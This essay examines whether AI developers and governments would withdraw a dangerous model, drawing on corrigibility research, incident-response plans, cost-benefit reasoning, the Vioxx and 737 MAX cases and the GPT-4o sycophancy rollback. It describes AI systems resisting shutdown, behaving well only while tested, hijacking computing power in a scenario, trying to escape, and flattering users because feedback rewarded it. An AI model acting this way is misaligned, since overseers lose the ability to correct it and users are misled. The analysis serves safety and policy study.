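# Whether developers and governments would withdraw a dangerous AI model

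## What a rollback needs from the model and from the people in charge

Reversible deployment means releasing an AI system on the understanding that its developer can withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Developers can in principle withdraw most commercial language models, because the models run on computers that the developers own or rent. Customers send requests over the internet and never hold a copy, so the developer can replace the model or cut off access.

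The idea is partly a reply to the worry that the first serious mistake with a very capable AI may also be the last, since a system able to overpower the people who run it would leave them no second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* restates this worry for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that whatever they learn has to carry over to systems strong enough to do it.

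Others object that people can learn a lot beforehand. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) places the "first critical try" at the first moment when an AI, or a group of AIs, could disempower all humans if it tried. Until then, people can still learn from failures they survive, for example by catching an AI trying to take over. He also thinks the world can avoid some of these moments altogether by making sure no single system grows strong enough. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay collects similar replies from the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Sam Marks, who both expect people to learn a good deal from trial and error on weaker systems.

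*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bases a plan on that expectation. Anthropic concedes that nobody is likely to understand alignment (getting an AI to act as its developers intend) well enough to be sure of success at the first attempt. It proposes to audit each model with many methods at once. If a warning sign appeared, staff would look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release so that they could repeat the process. Anthropic limits the plan to systems of roughly human-expert ability, and admits that each round of correction favours models whose problems the tests happen to miss.

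Yudkowsky answers plans of this kind with the story of Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers foresaw that it might need remote repairs, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. A correction system can help only with faults that leave the system itself working. For a deployed AI, that system includes both a model that accepts correction and people who order it.

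### Rollback, withdrawal, pause and corrigibility

A rollback replaces a deployed model or update with an earlier version. A withdrawal ends access to a deployed model, or to one of its features, temporarily or permanently. A pause stops training, testing or internal use of a model for a time, so it can happen before the public has seen anything. A cancelled release is a decision not to deploy a model the public has never used. The four affect other people quite differently. A rollback leaves customers with an older product that still works, whereas a withdrawal may leave them with nothing. A cancelled release takes nothing away from anyone outside the company, though the company gives up revenue it had planned on.

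Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let people correct, replace or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the usual definition, from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues: a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have incentives to resist by default. A system can have these incentives without malice, because being switched off would make it less able to achieve almost any goal.

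*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) breaks the definition into separate conditions. The system must shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button, and it must have no incentive to prevent this or to press the button itself. Any successor or sub-agent it builds must also obey shutdown commands. The system must do its ordinary work until somebody shuts it down.

Researchers have tried to make AI systems accept shutdown indirectly, by designing a system that is unsure what people want and so treats an attempt to stop it as evidence that it should stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that this approach can fail when the designers have specified that uncertainty wrongly. This is a serious weakness because people need a shutdown button for cases where everything else has failed, and the button adds little if it works only when the rest of the design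 is right.

Model resistance is behaviour by an AI system that hinders its correction, whether openly or by concealment. Institutional reluctance is the failure of a company or government to order a withdrawal or pause that the evidence warrants, which leaves even a perfectly corrigible model in service.

### Corrections short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, set out an early plan for the human side of a rollback. It adapted incident response from cybersecurity to the most capable AI models. O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that others will arise only after release, when users find ways to get more out of a model by connecting it to tools or running it as an autonomous agent.

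Their list of possible responses begins well below a full shutdown:

| Kind of correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests, outputs, users or applications |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in, remove customers' ability to retrain it, limit how far it acts on its own |
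| Restrictions on use | Bar high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other tools |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review approves |

A developer can combine these options. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, and autonomous agents built on its model are then found in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. Having so many options is meant to make it easier to act early, since a company will accept a small disruption to its business on weaker evidence than a large one.

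A rollback requires the developer to still control the model. If a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or someone steals them, the developer cannot decommission the systems that other people build with them, as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out.

### Five steps from a fault to a lasting withdrawal

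A withdrawal happens and lasts only if someone notices the fault, the people in charge believe it, they decide to act, staff carry out the order, and the order holds under pressure. If any of these five steps fails, the model keeps running or comes back. If each step had a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, all five would succeed about 59% of the time.

Problems are hard to notice because a widely used model produces far more material than any security team can read. Automatic alarms help, but O'Brien and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff who have dealt with many false alarms come to treat the next one as false too. Attackers can spread their actions over so long a period that nobody connects them, and some harms, such as slow social effects, never look like an incident. Harm can also happen quickly, as in 2012, when a fault in the trading software of Knight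 Capital, an American financial firm, cost it $440 million in under an hour. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore requires detection and intervention together to take less time than the AI system needs for any action that affects safety. A resisting model would make problems even harder to notice, since it might recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.

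Whoever raises the alarm has to convince people further up. Anthropic expects many warning signs to be ambiguous, because behavioural tests cannot cleanly separate a mistake from an intention, and tools that inspect a model's internal workings lose information. By the essay's standard, a reaction is warranted when well-informed experts think the model is less well aligned than expected, or see a non-negligible chance that it is severely misaligned. But the essay adds that these judgments must take account of competition, and that deeper investigation is prudent when a developer has reasonable assurance that rivals are not already taking much greater risks. Commercial considerations therefore enter while people are still working out what the evidence means, before anyone has proposed a withdrawal. Money already spent on the model adds to this commercial pressure.

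People who do believe a warning may still leave the model running. O'Brien and colleagues list several reasons a company might hesitate. A withdrawal can break products that customers have built on the model, which damages the company's reputation. Revenue stops during the outage, and some customers move to a competitor. A company whose contracts do not reserve the right to withdraw a model may face legal claims. Rivals, which may be less careful, gain what the company loses. Freely available models may also reach the same capabilities before long, which would reduce the safety benefit of a withdrawal. In 2023 the evidence on how strongly competition influenced companies was mixed. Staff at leading companies had described delaying products for safety tests, while press reports described others rushing products out. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* expresses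 doubt that companies would necessarily stop deploying AIs even with strong evidence that those AIs were trying to escape.

Vague rules make it easier to put off the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's written commitment to "pause development when necessary" and to remove a model from the market as a last resort. The reviewers asked for more detail on what would trigger either step, so that the developer would settle the conditions in advance. Otherwise, the people with the most to lose from a pause decide during the emergency whether it is necessary.

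A rollback also depends on who may order it. Toyota gave every worker on its production line a cord that could stop the line, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies consider sharing authority in a similar way. They favour automatic responses where a person would be too slow, such as when a model is about to output the design of a pathogen. In another of their scenarios, a model begins to hijack computing power at one in the morning. By five, the security team realises something has gone badly wrong, and its leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep, as a written plan authorises. This works only if senior management has handed over the power beforehand and will not punish the person who uses it.

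Carrying out the order is a technical matter that companies can prepare for. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an off-switch as a set of documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a particular customer, retiring a model version with notice, and closing the whole platform under specified catastrophic conditions. A second company is often involved. For example, Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, has its own terms for revoking access to certain Claude models it hosts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that companies have already restricted or revoked access in comparatively minor incidents, and recommends regular drills so that staff remember the procedure. But three years after O'Brien and colleagues wrote their plan, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) found that incident response for AI was still fragmented and sometimes improvised, and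 listed rollback to a known-safe version among the tools that still needed development.

Staff may also be afraid to cut off a model that a hospital or power company relies on, because doing so could itself cause deaths. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* therefore rules out any technical or operational dependency that would prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency has formed anyway, the operator must remove it before the system continues safety-relevant work. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers and their critical customers agree on a substitute before release, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

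A company can also reverse a withdrawal after staff have carried it out. A lasting repair may take weeks of experiments, and customers press for the return of the service the whole time. Contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime add to this pressure, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies. They also want a very high bar for putting a dangerous model back into service, preferably with outside testers involved. Past withdrawals provide little evidence of whether companies would resist such pressure. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that produced false statements, after three days. Few customers depended on either model by then. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products came to rely on them.

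### When a withdrawal is worth its cost, and to whom

Much of this reluctance needs no bad faith or confusion to explain it. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is right, *H* the harm that follows if it is right and nobody acts, *r* the share of that harm that acting now avoids, and *L* the cost of the withdrawal. Withdrawal is worth it for society when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *L*.

A developer usually bears only part of the harm, through damages, fines and lost trade, while strangers bear the rest. If the developer's share is *s*, and it considers only its own interest, it acts when

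*s* × *p* × *r* × *H* > *L*.

An invented example shows how much the two conditions can differ. Suppose a warning has a 5 percent chance of being right (*p* = 0.05), the harm would be $100 billion, and acting now would avoid half of it (*r* = 0.5). The expected harm avoided is 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $2.5 billion. The model earns $0.05 billion a day, so withdrawing it for 30 days costs $1.5 billion, and society gains a net $1 billion. A developer that counts only a fifth of the avoided harm (*s* = 0.2) weighs $0.5 billion against the same $1.5 billion cost, so it keeps the model running.

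By the same figures, a withdrawal is worthwhile for society once the chance that the warning is right exceeds 3 percent, but it pays for the developer only above 15 percent. Between those thresholds, the developer has no financial reason to make a withdrawal that is worthwhile for society. Waiting for better evidence does not reliably close this gap, because *r* shrinks in the meantime, and a withdrawal cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

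Lost revenue is only a proxy for the social cost in this example. The social cost is higher when customers value the service at much more than they pay for it, and far higher when an outage endangers lives. It is lower when customers can switch to a similar product for a month with little inconvenience.

Competition raises *L* for the developer. Suppose a fifth of the revenue goes to rivals during the withdrawal and stays with them for another 180 days after the model returns. That adds $1.8 billion and brings the developer's cost to $3.3 billion. At *s* = 0.2, the developer would now withdraw the model only if the warning had at least a 33 percent chance of being right, and even a developer that bore all the harm would not withdraw it at 5 percent. Most of the extra $1.8 billion is not a loss to society, because rivals earn it. Competition can also lower *r*. If a rival keeps selling a model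 with the same fault and *r* falls to 0.25 as a result, the expected harm avoided drops to $1.25 billion. A withdrawal by one company alone is then no longer worth its $1.5 billion cost, even to society, although a withdrawal by both companies might be.

The range of milder corrections also changes the calculation, and not always for the better. A filter might avoid only a tenth of the harm and cost the developer $0.05 billion over the month. The avoided harm is worth $0.1 billion to the developer, so it would install the filter and could then truthfully report that it had responded to the warning. Society would come out $0.45 billion ahead, less than half of what full withdrawal would have brought.

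Liability raises *s*. In the original example, a developer that had to pay for more than 60 percent of the harm would withdraw the model out of self-interest. But no company can pay out more than it owns. One with $30 billion in assets bears at most $30 billion of a $100 billion disaster, even if the law makes it liable for the full amount. That caps *s* at 0.3, so the company's share of the avoided harm is $0.75 billion, less than the $1.5 billion it would lose by withdrawing the model. O'Brien and colleagues mention another remedy, based on the mutual insurance clubs in which shipowners pool large losses. An AI developers' club could cover part of what a member loses when it has to pull a model, provided that its rules kept companies from free-riding on the others. If the club paid 60 percent of the loss, *L* would fall to $0.6 billion. A developer with *s* = 0.3 would then withdraw its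 model, but one with *s* = 0.2 still would not.

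## How long companies and regulators took to act on failing products: Vioxx and the Boeing 737 MAX

AI developers have withdrawn few models, all recently, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a withdrawal was justified. Medicine and aviation have older cases in which investigators later established the harm, so we know how long it took to get from the first warning to the withdrawal. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for more than four years after a trial linked it to heart attacks. Airlines flew the Boeing 737 MAX for four and a half months after its first crash.

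Both companies had spent heavily on their products before any warning came. The decision rule in the previous section excludes this spending because withdrawing a product cannot recover it, but psychologists have found that people often let such spending influence their decisions.

### Experiments on money already spent

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million, while others read that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it far more than students who had inherited the choice.

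The result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the exercise with 365 Polish speakers and found that people gave more to whichever product was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. They left out a step in which the original students justified their first decision in writing, which may have affected the result. Earlier attempts also had mixed results: one found the effect in simulated management decisions, another found none in marketing, and a third found it among German but not Chinese participants. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support.

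There is better evidence that past spending influences decisions regardless of who chose to spend it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked 48 students to imagine that they ran an aircraft company whose $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar was 90 percent complete. A competitor had just begun selling a faster and far more economical one. Forty-one students said they would still spend the last 10 percent of the budget. When another 60 students were asked whether to spend $1 million on the same uncompetitive plane with nothing yet invested, only 10 said yes. Arkes and Blumer also tried a price of $10 million, in case students thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, and again 10 out of 60 said yes.

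Arkes and Blumer asked two more groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Those with money already in the project put its chances at 41 out of 100, on average, and those without put them at 34. So past spending may affect what people believe about a warning as well as what they do about it. But seven points is a small difference, and the experiment could not show whether optimism led people to spend or was a way to justify the spending.

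In the plane story, as Conlon and Garland (1993) pointed out, the students who had spent most of the money were also close to finishing, and people may simply like to finish things. A field experiment by Arkes and Blumer avoids this problem by randomly giving some buyers of a theatre season ticket a discount. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, against about 3.3 for those who had paid less. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season.

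*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 100 results from research done between 1976 and 2013. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical person who had already spent money would be more willing to continue than about two-thirds of those who had not. Training in economics made no reliable difference. The effect was stronger when there was a long gap between the first investment and the later decision. It was weaker outside student samples, so applying it to executives calls for caution. Real rewards do not eliminate the effect. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), 23 percent of people who had worked to earn a lottery ticket kept it when they could exchange it for a plainly better one.

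None of these decisions would have hurt anybody else, but *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on decisions that could. In one story, a babysitter has taken two children to a film, using either a free voucher or $50 of tickets, and the film either is boring or terrifies one of the children. In the largest experiment, with 181 people, past spending raised the stated likelihood of carrying on by 9.8 points out of 100 when nobody suffered and by 4.3 points when somebody did. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found no such reduction. Visible harm to a child in the next seat probably makes people less influenced by money already spent, but the people a drug or an aircraft may kill are strangers, and the harm to them is uncertain.

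Hamzagic and colleagues conjecture that Boeing may have felt it had invested too much in the 737 MAX to change course. This would be hard to confirm. Continuing to sell a product protects a company's future income as well as its past investment, and the income alone could explain most of what Merck and Boeing did.

### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a drug for arthritis and other pain. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx acted almost entirely on COX-2. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 20 May 1999. By then, the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues had found that drugs of this type reduce the body's production of prostacyclin. Because prostacyclin widens blood vessels and hinders clotting, this finding was a biological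 reason to watch for heart attacks.

Merck had already begun a large trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Doctors gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for about nine months. Merck received the results in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 serious stomach problems per 100 patients a year, against 4.5 on naproxen, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 4 on naproxen. The report Bombardier and colleagues published that November in the *New England Journal of Medicine* included only 17 of the 20, because the other three occurred after the cut-off date for heart problems. The journal's editors later objected that this date was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, and that some of the authors had known of the missing cases before publication.

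Merck said that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. Naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, somewhat as aspirin does, so patients taking it might have had unusually few heart attacks even if Vioxx did no harm. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them. Merck publicised its explanation, and in September 2001 the FDA sent the company a warning letter about promotion that played down the heart findings. The Vioxx label did not include the findings until April 2002, after long negotiations over the wording. Until Congress gave it the power in 2007, the FDA could not dictate a drug's label and could only threaten to take the drug off the market.

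Sales of Vioxx meanwhile reached about $2.5 billion a year, roughly a ninth of Merck's revenue. The evidence that led Merck to withdraw it came from APPROVe, a Merck trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. The trial compared 25 milligrams a day with a placebo in 2,586 people, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain any difference between the groups. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) counted 46 people with heart attacks, strokes and similar events on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Allowing for time in the trial, the rate was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx. The trial's safety monitors recommended stopping it in September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September, within about a week of hearing from them. Merck's shares lost more than a quarter of their value that day.

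Of the five steps from a fault to a lasting withdrawal, noticing went reasonably well, since Merck had the VIGOR results ten months after approval. Belief was the step that failed, because Merck took another 54 months to accept that the drug was dangerous. It then decided and acted within days. The withdrawal also lasted, even though a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 that Vioxx could return to the market.

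The FDA was slower than the company and never ordered a withdrawal. David Graham, a drug-safety officer at the agency, told the Senate in November 2004 that the agency's structure was part of the problem. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, so it had its own earlier judgment to defend. Staw's students were in a similar position, but given the failed replications, nobody can say how much of the delay this explains.

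Graham and colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That averages about 1,400 to 2,200 cases a month over the 64 months the drug was sold. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, just under two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019

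The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could activate it, and it activated again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

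On 29 October 2018 a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Investigators soon found that a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the next day the FAA ordered them to add flight manual instructions for cutting power to the system that MCAS used. Boeing also started work on new software, but the aircraft stayed in service.

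In an analysis dated 3 December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a software change, a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle a malfunction correctly. A committee of the House of Representatives made the analysis public a year later.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. The crew had cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface, as the new instructions required, but at that speed they could not move the surface by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

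China's regulator was the first national authority to ground the MAX, on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March. That evening Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, still said his agency had found no basis for grounding it. Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on 13 March, citing satellite data that showed similar flight paths in the two accidents, and the United States grounded it later that day. Boeing said it supported the decision.

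Boeing and the regulator recognized a problem with the 737 MAX but failed to decide promptly to ground it. Some people at Boeing had noticed the problem years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. After the Lion Air crash, both the company and the regulator accepted that the software needed repair, but in the meantime they only gave pilots new instructions, which did not work. Once the grounding was finally ordered, it was carried out within hours. It lasted 20 months in the United States, although Boeing repeatedly announced earlier dates for the aircraft's return and eventually put the cost at about $20 billion.

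Boeing and the FAA were about equally slow to act between the two crashes. Boeing could have advised airlines to park the aircraft, and the FAA could have ordered them to. After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft about two days later than China did. American newspapers reported that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had called President Trump on 12 March to vouch for the aircraft.

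### Whether the early evidence was ambiguous

Merck and Boeing both later argued that the danger became clear only afterwards. Merck's defence is stronger, at least for 2000. If naproxen alone explained the VIGOR result, it would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks, prevents between a quarter and a third of them. But VIGOR recorded so few heart attacks that, on the published figures, the true reduction might have been as small as 30 percent, which a drug similar to aspirin could have produced.

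Merck could also cite a 2001 analysis by Konstam and colleagues, several of them Merck employees. It pooled the company's studies, with about 28,000 patients, and found no increase in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular disease compared with a placebo. The estimated rate was 16 percent lower on Vioxx, but the range of uncertainty ran from 49 percent lower to 38 percent higher. The analysis therefore could not rule out an increase that would have mattered a great deal in a drug taken by millions.

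Jüni and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the *Lancet* in December 2004. They counted only heart attacks and added up the randomised trials in the order their results arrived. By the end of 2000, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, the risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times that on the comparison treatments, and chance was an unlikely explanation. They found little sign that the excess depended on whether the comparison was naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. They already knew about the drug's risks and withdrawal, which may have influenced their choice of what to count. Even so, the trials they added up existed at the time, and if they were right, about 45 months of avoidable sales followed. At the average monthly rate implied by Graham and colleagues, those sales would account for between 62,000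 and 98,000 cases of serious heart disease.

The biggest weakness in Merck's defence is that the company did so little to find out whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. It could have run a trial designed to answer that question, but it waited for trials it had started for other reasons, and sold about $9 billion worth of the drug between the end of 2000 and the withdrawal. The ambiguity may have justified keeping Vioxx on sale for some months in 2000 with a prominent warning, but it did not justify promoting the reassuring explanation for years without testing it.

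Muilenburg told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing would have grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash if it had known what it later learned. His claim had some merit. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in that crash, including a wrongly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same malfunction, cut power to the electric stabilizer trim and landed safely.

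The FAA's estimate also looks less damning when converted into the risk over a few months. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, fifteen crashes amount to about one per 9,500 aircraft-years. The roughly 350 aircraft in service between 3 December and 10 March flew for about 93 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash in that period was around 1 percent. At about 190 deaths per crash, the expected loss was two lives, and few regulators would have grounded 350 airliners to prevent it.

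But the FAA's estimate fitted the evidence badly even at the time. Before the Lion Air crash, the entire fleet had flown for fewer than 200 aircraft-years. If the FAA's rate had been right, the chance of losing an aircraft so soon would have been about 2 percent. Taken at face value, one crash in under 200 aircraft-years implied a more than one-in-three chance of another before 10 March. A single accident is a poor basis for a rate, and the new instructions should have lowered the risk, so the true risk in December was probably somewhere between the FAA's estimate and this higher one. The mistake was to treat the FAA's estimate as certain. It depended on the assumption about pilots, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of pilots' reactions had left out the many simultaneous alarms that a failed sensor sets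 off.

Boeing also knew more about the problem than it told the public, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The SEC said an internal review after the Lion Air crash had found that MCAS was a continuing safety issue that needed fixing. Boeing then issued a press release that emphasised the role of the pilots and maintenance and assured the public that the aircraft was safe. In 2022 the company paid $200 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

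The regulators who grounded the 737 MAX on 11 and 12 March had no more data than the FAA. Two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and China and the European Union considered that enough to stop flights until the crashes were explained. The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause first. There was the same disagreement over whether to act without proof in the case of Vioxx, which stayed on sale as long as an innocent explanation remained possible.

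Withdrawing a product before a warning is confirmed can also do harm, which Vioxx and the 737 MAX don't illustrate because the warnings about both turned out to be right. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, stopped selling it because of lawsuits alleging birth defects. Later research did not support the allegation, but American women went without the drug for thirty years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under another name in 2013.

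### How far the comparison reaches

A developer can cut off a hosted AI model in minutes, while Merck had to recover tablets from pharmacies and homes. This speed mostly helps with carrying out an order to remove a product, which went well in both cases. Merck took 54 months to order a withdrawal, and Boeing and the FAA took four and a half months to order a grounding. Faster removal would not have shortened either delay. Being able to act quickly could still help indirectly, because a developer can restore a model as quickly as it removed it, so a two-day suspension during an investigation would be far less disruptive than a drug recall.

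Harm from a language model may be harder to prove than harm from a drug or an aircraft. Heart attacks and crashes are unmistakable events that doctors and accident investigators already record, and a wrecked aircraft contains a flight recorder. No comparable system counts the harm done by a language model. If a user comes to harm after months of conversation, the developer can nearly always point to other causes, much as Merck pointed to naproxen. Developers also change their models often, so the version that caused a problem may be gone before anyone has collected enough cases to show it. A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a drug does not do.

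AI developers can detect common, minor faults more easily than Merck could. They can run the same model thousands of times on the same request, or give half of their users an older version and compare the complaints within days. These methods work only if the harm is frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate during the test. The argument over Vioxx was settled only after 72 people had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, and the 737 MAX was grounded only after two crashes. If a model's first serious failure could be a catastrophe, its developer would have to act on weaker evidence than Merck had in 2000.

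## GPT-4o: an update withdrawn in days and a model restored after protest

Merck took 54 months to withdraw Vioxx after the first strong warning about the drug, while OpenAI took four days to start withdrawing an update that had made its language model GPT-4o flatter its users. The fault was common and, for most people, mild, which made it easy to detect. In August 2025, a little over three months later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, but restored it within days because customers protested. It removed the model again in February 2026 and did not reverse that decision.

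OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Many people had therefore used it daily for more than a year by the time OpenAI tried to replace it.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. Besides flattering people, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced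 the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

The fault came from training. OpenAI refines a model by having it write responses, scoring them on several measures, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, developers added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had explained more briefly that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

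The tests before release mostly favoured the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model at length before release said that this one felt slightly off, but they were thinking of its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

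The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as responses that exploit the quirks of the people judging them without being any better. The testers' judgment did not depend on what users liked, but OpenAI discounted it as subjective. The company has not disclosed how many testers objected or how strongly.

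OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can hardly tell whether the promise to block releases has changed any decision, because companies rarely announce updates they decide not to release.

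The rollback was easy for OpenAI. The previous version still existed, customers had been using it a week earlier, and nobody had had time to build a product or a habit around the new one. A company that acts quickly under those conditions may still hesitate to withdraw a model that customers depend on.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it ChatGPT's default and removed GPT-4o for most users without a transition period. During the launch presentation, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Thousands of people posted petitions, testimonials and complaints within hours, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

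Altman soon conceded, announcing during a question session on Reddit that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep choosing GPT-4o, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, an October 2026 article about the campaign. OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. GPT-4o returned within days as an option for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

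OpenAI had not presented the August removal as a safety measure. However, Wu records that on 26 August, less than three weeks after the removal, the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. By OpenAI's own account, the model it had just restored was worse than GPT-5 for people inclined to depend on a chatbot.

In September OpenAI tried a milder correction, announcing that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, whichever model the user had selected. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-conversation. Some users who had chosen GPT-4o for those conversations started a petition against the switching, but OpenAI kept it. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that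 GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and hoped that it would "die soon". The remark was personal, but it suggests that at least one employee saw retiring the model partly as a matter of safety.

### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models now offered the warmth and help with creative work that people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

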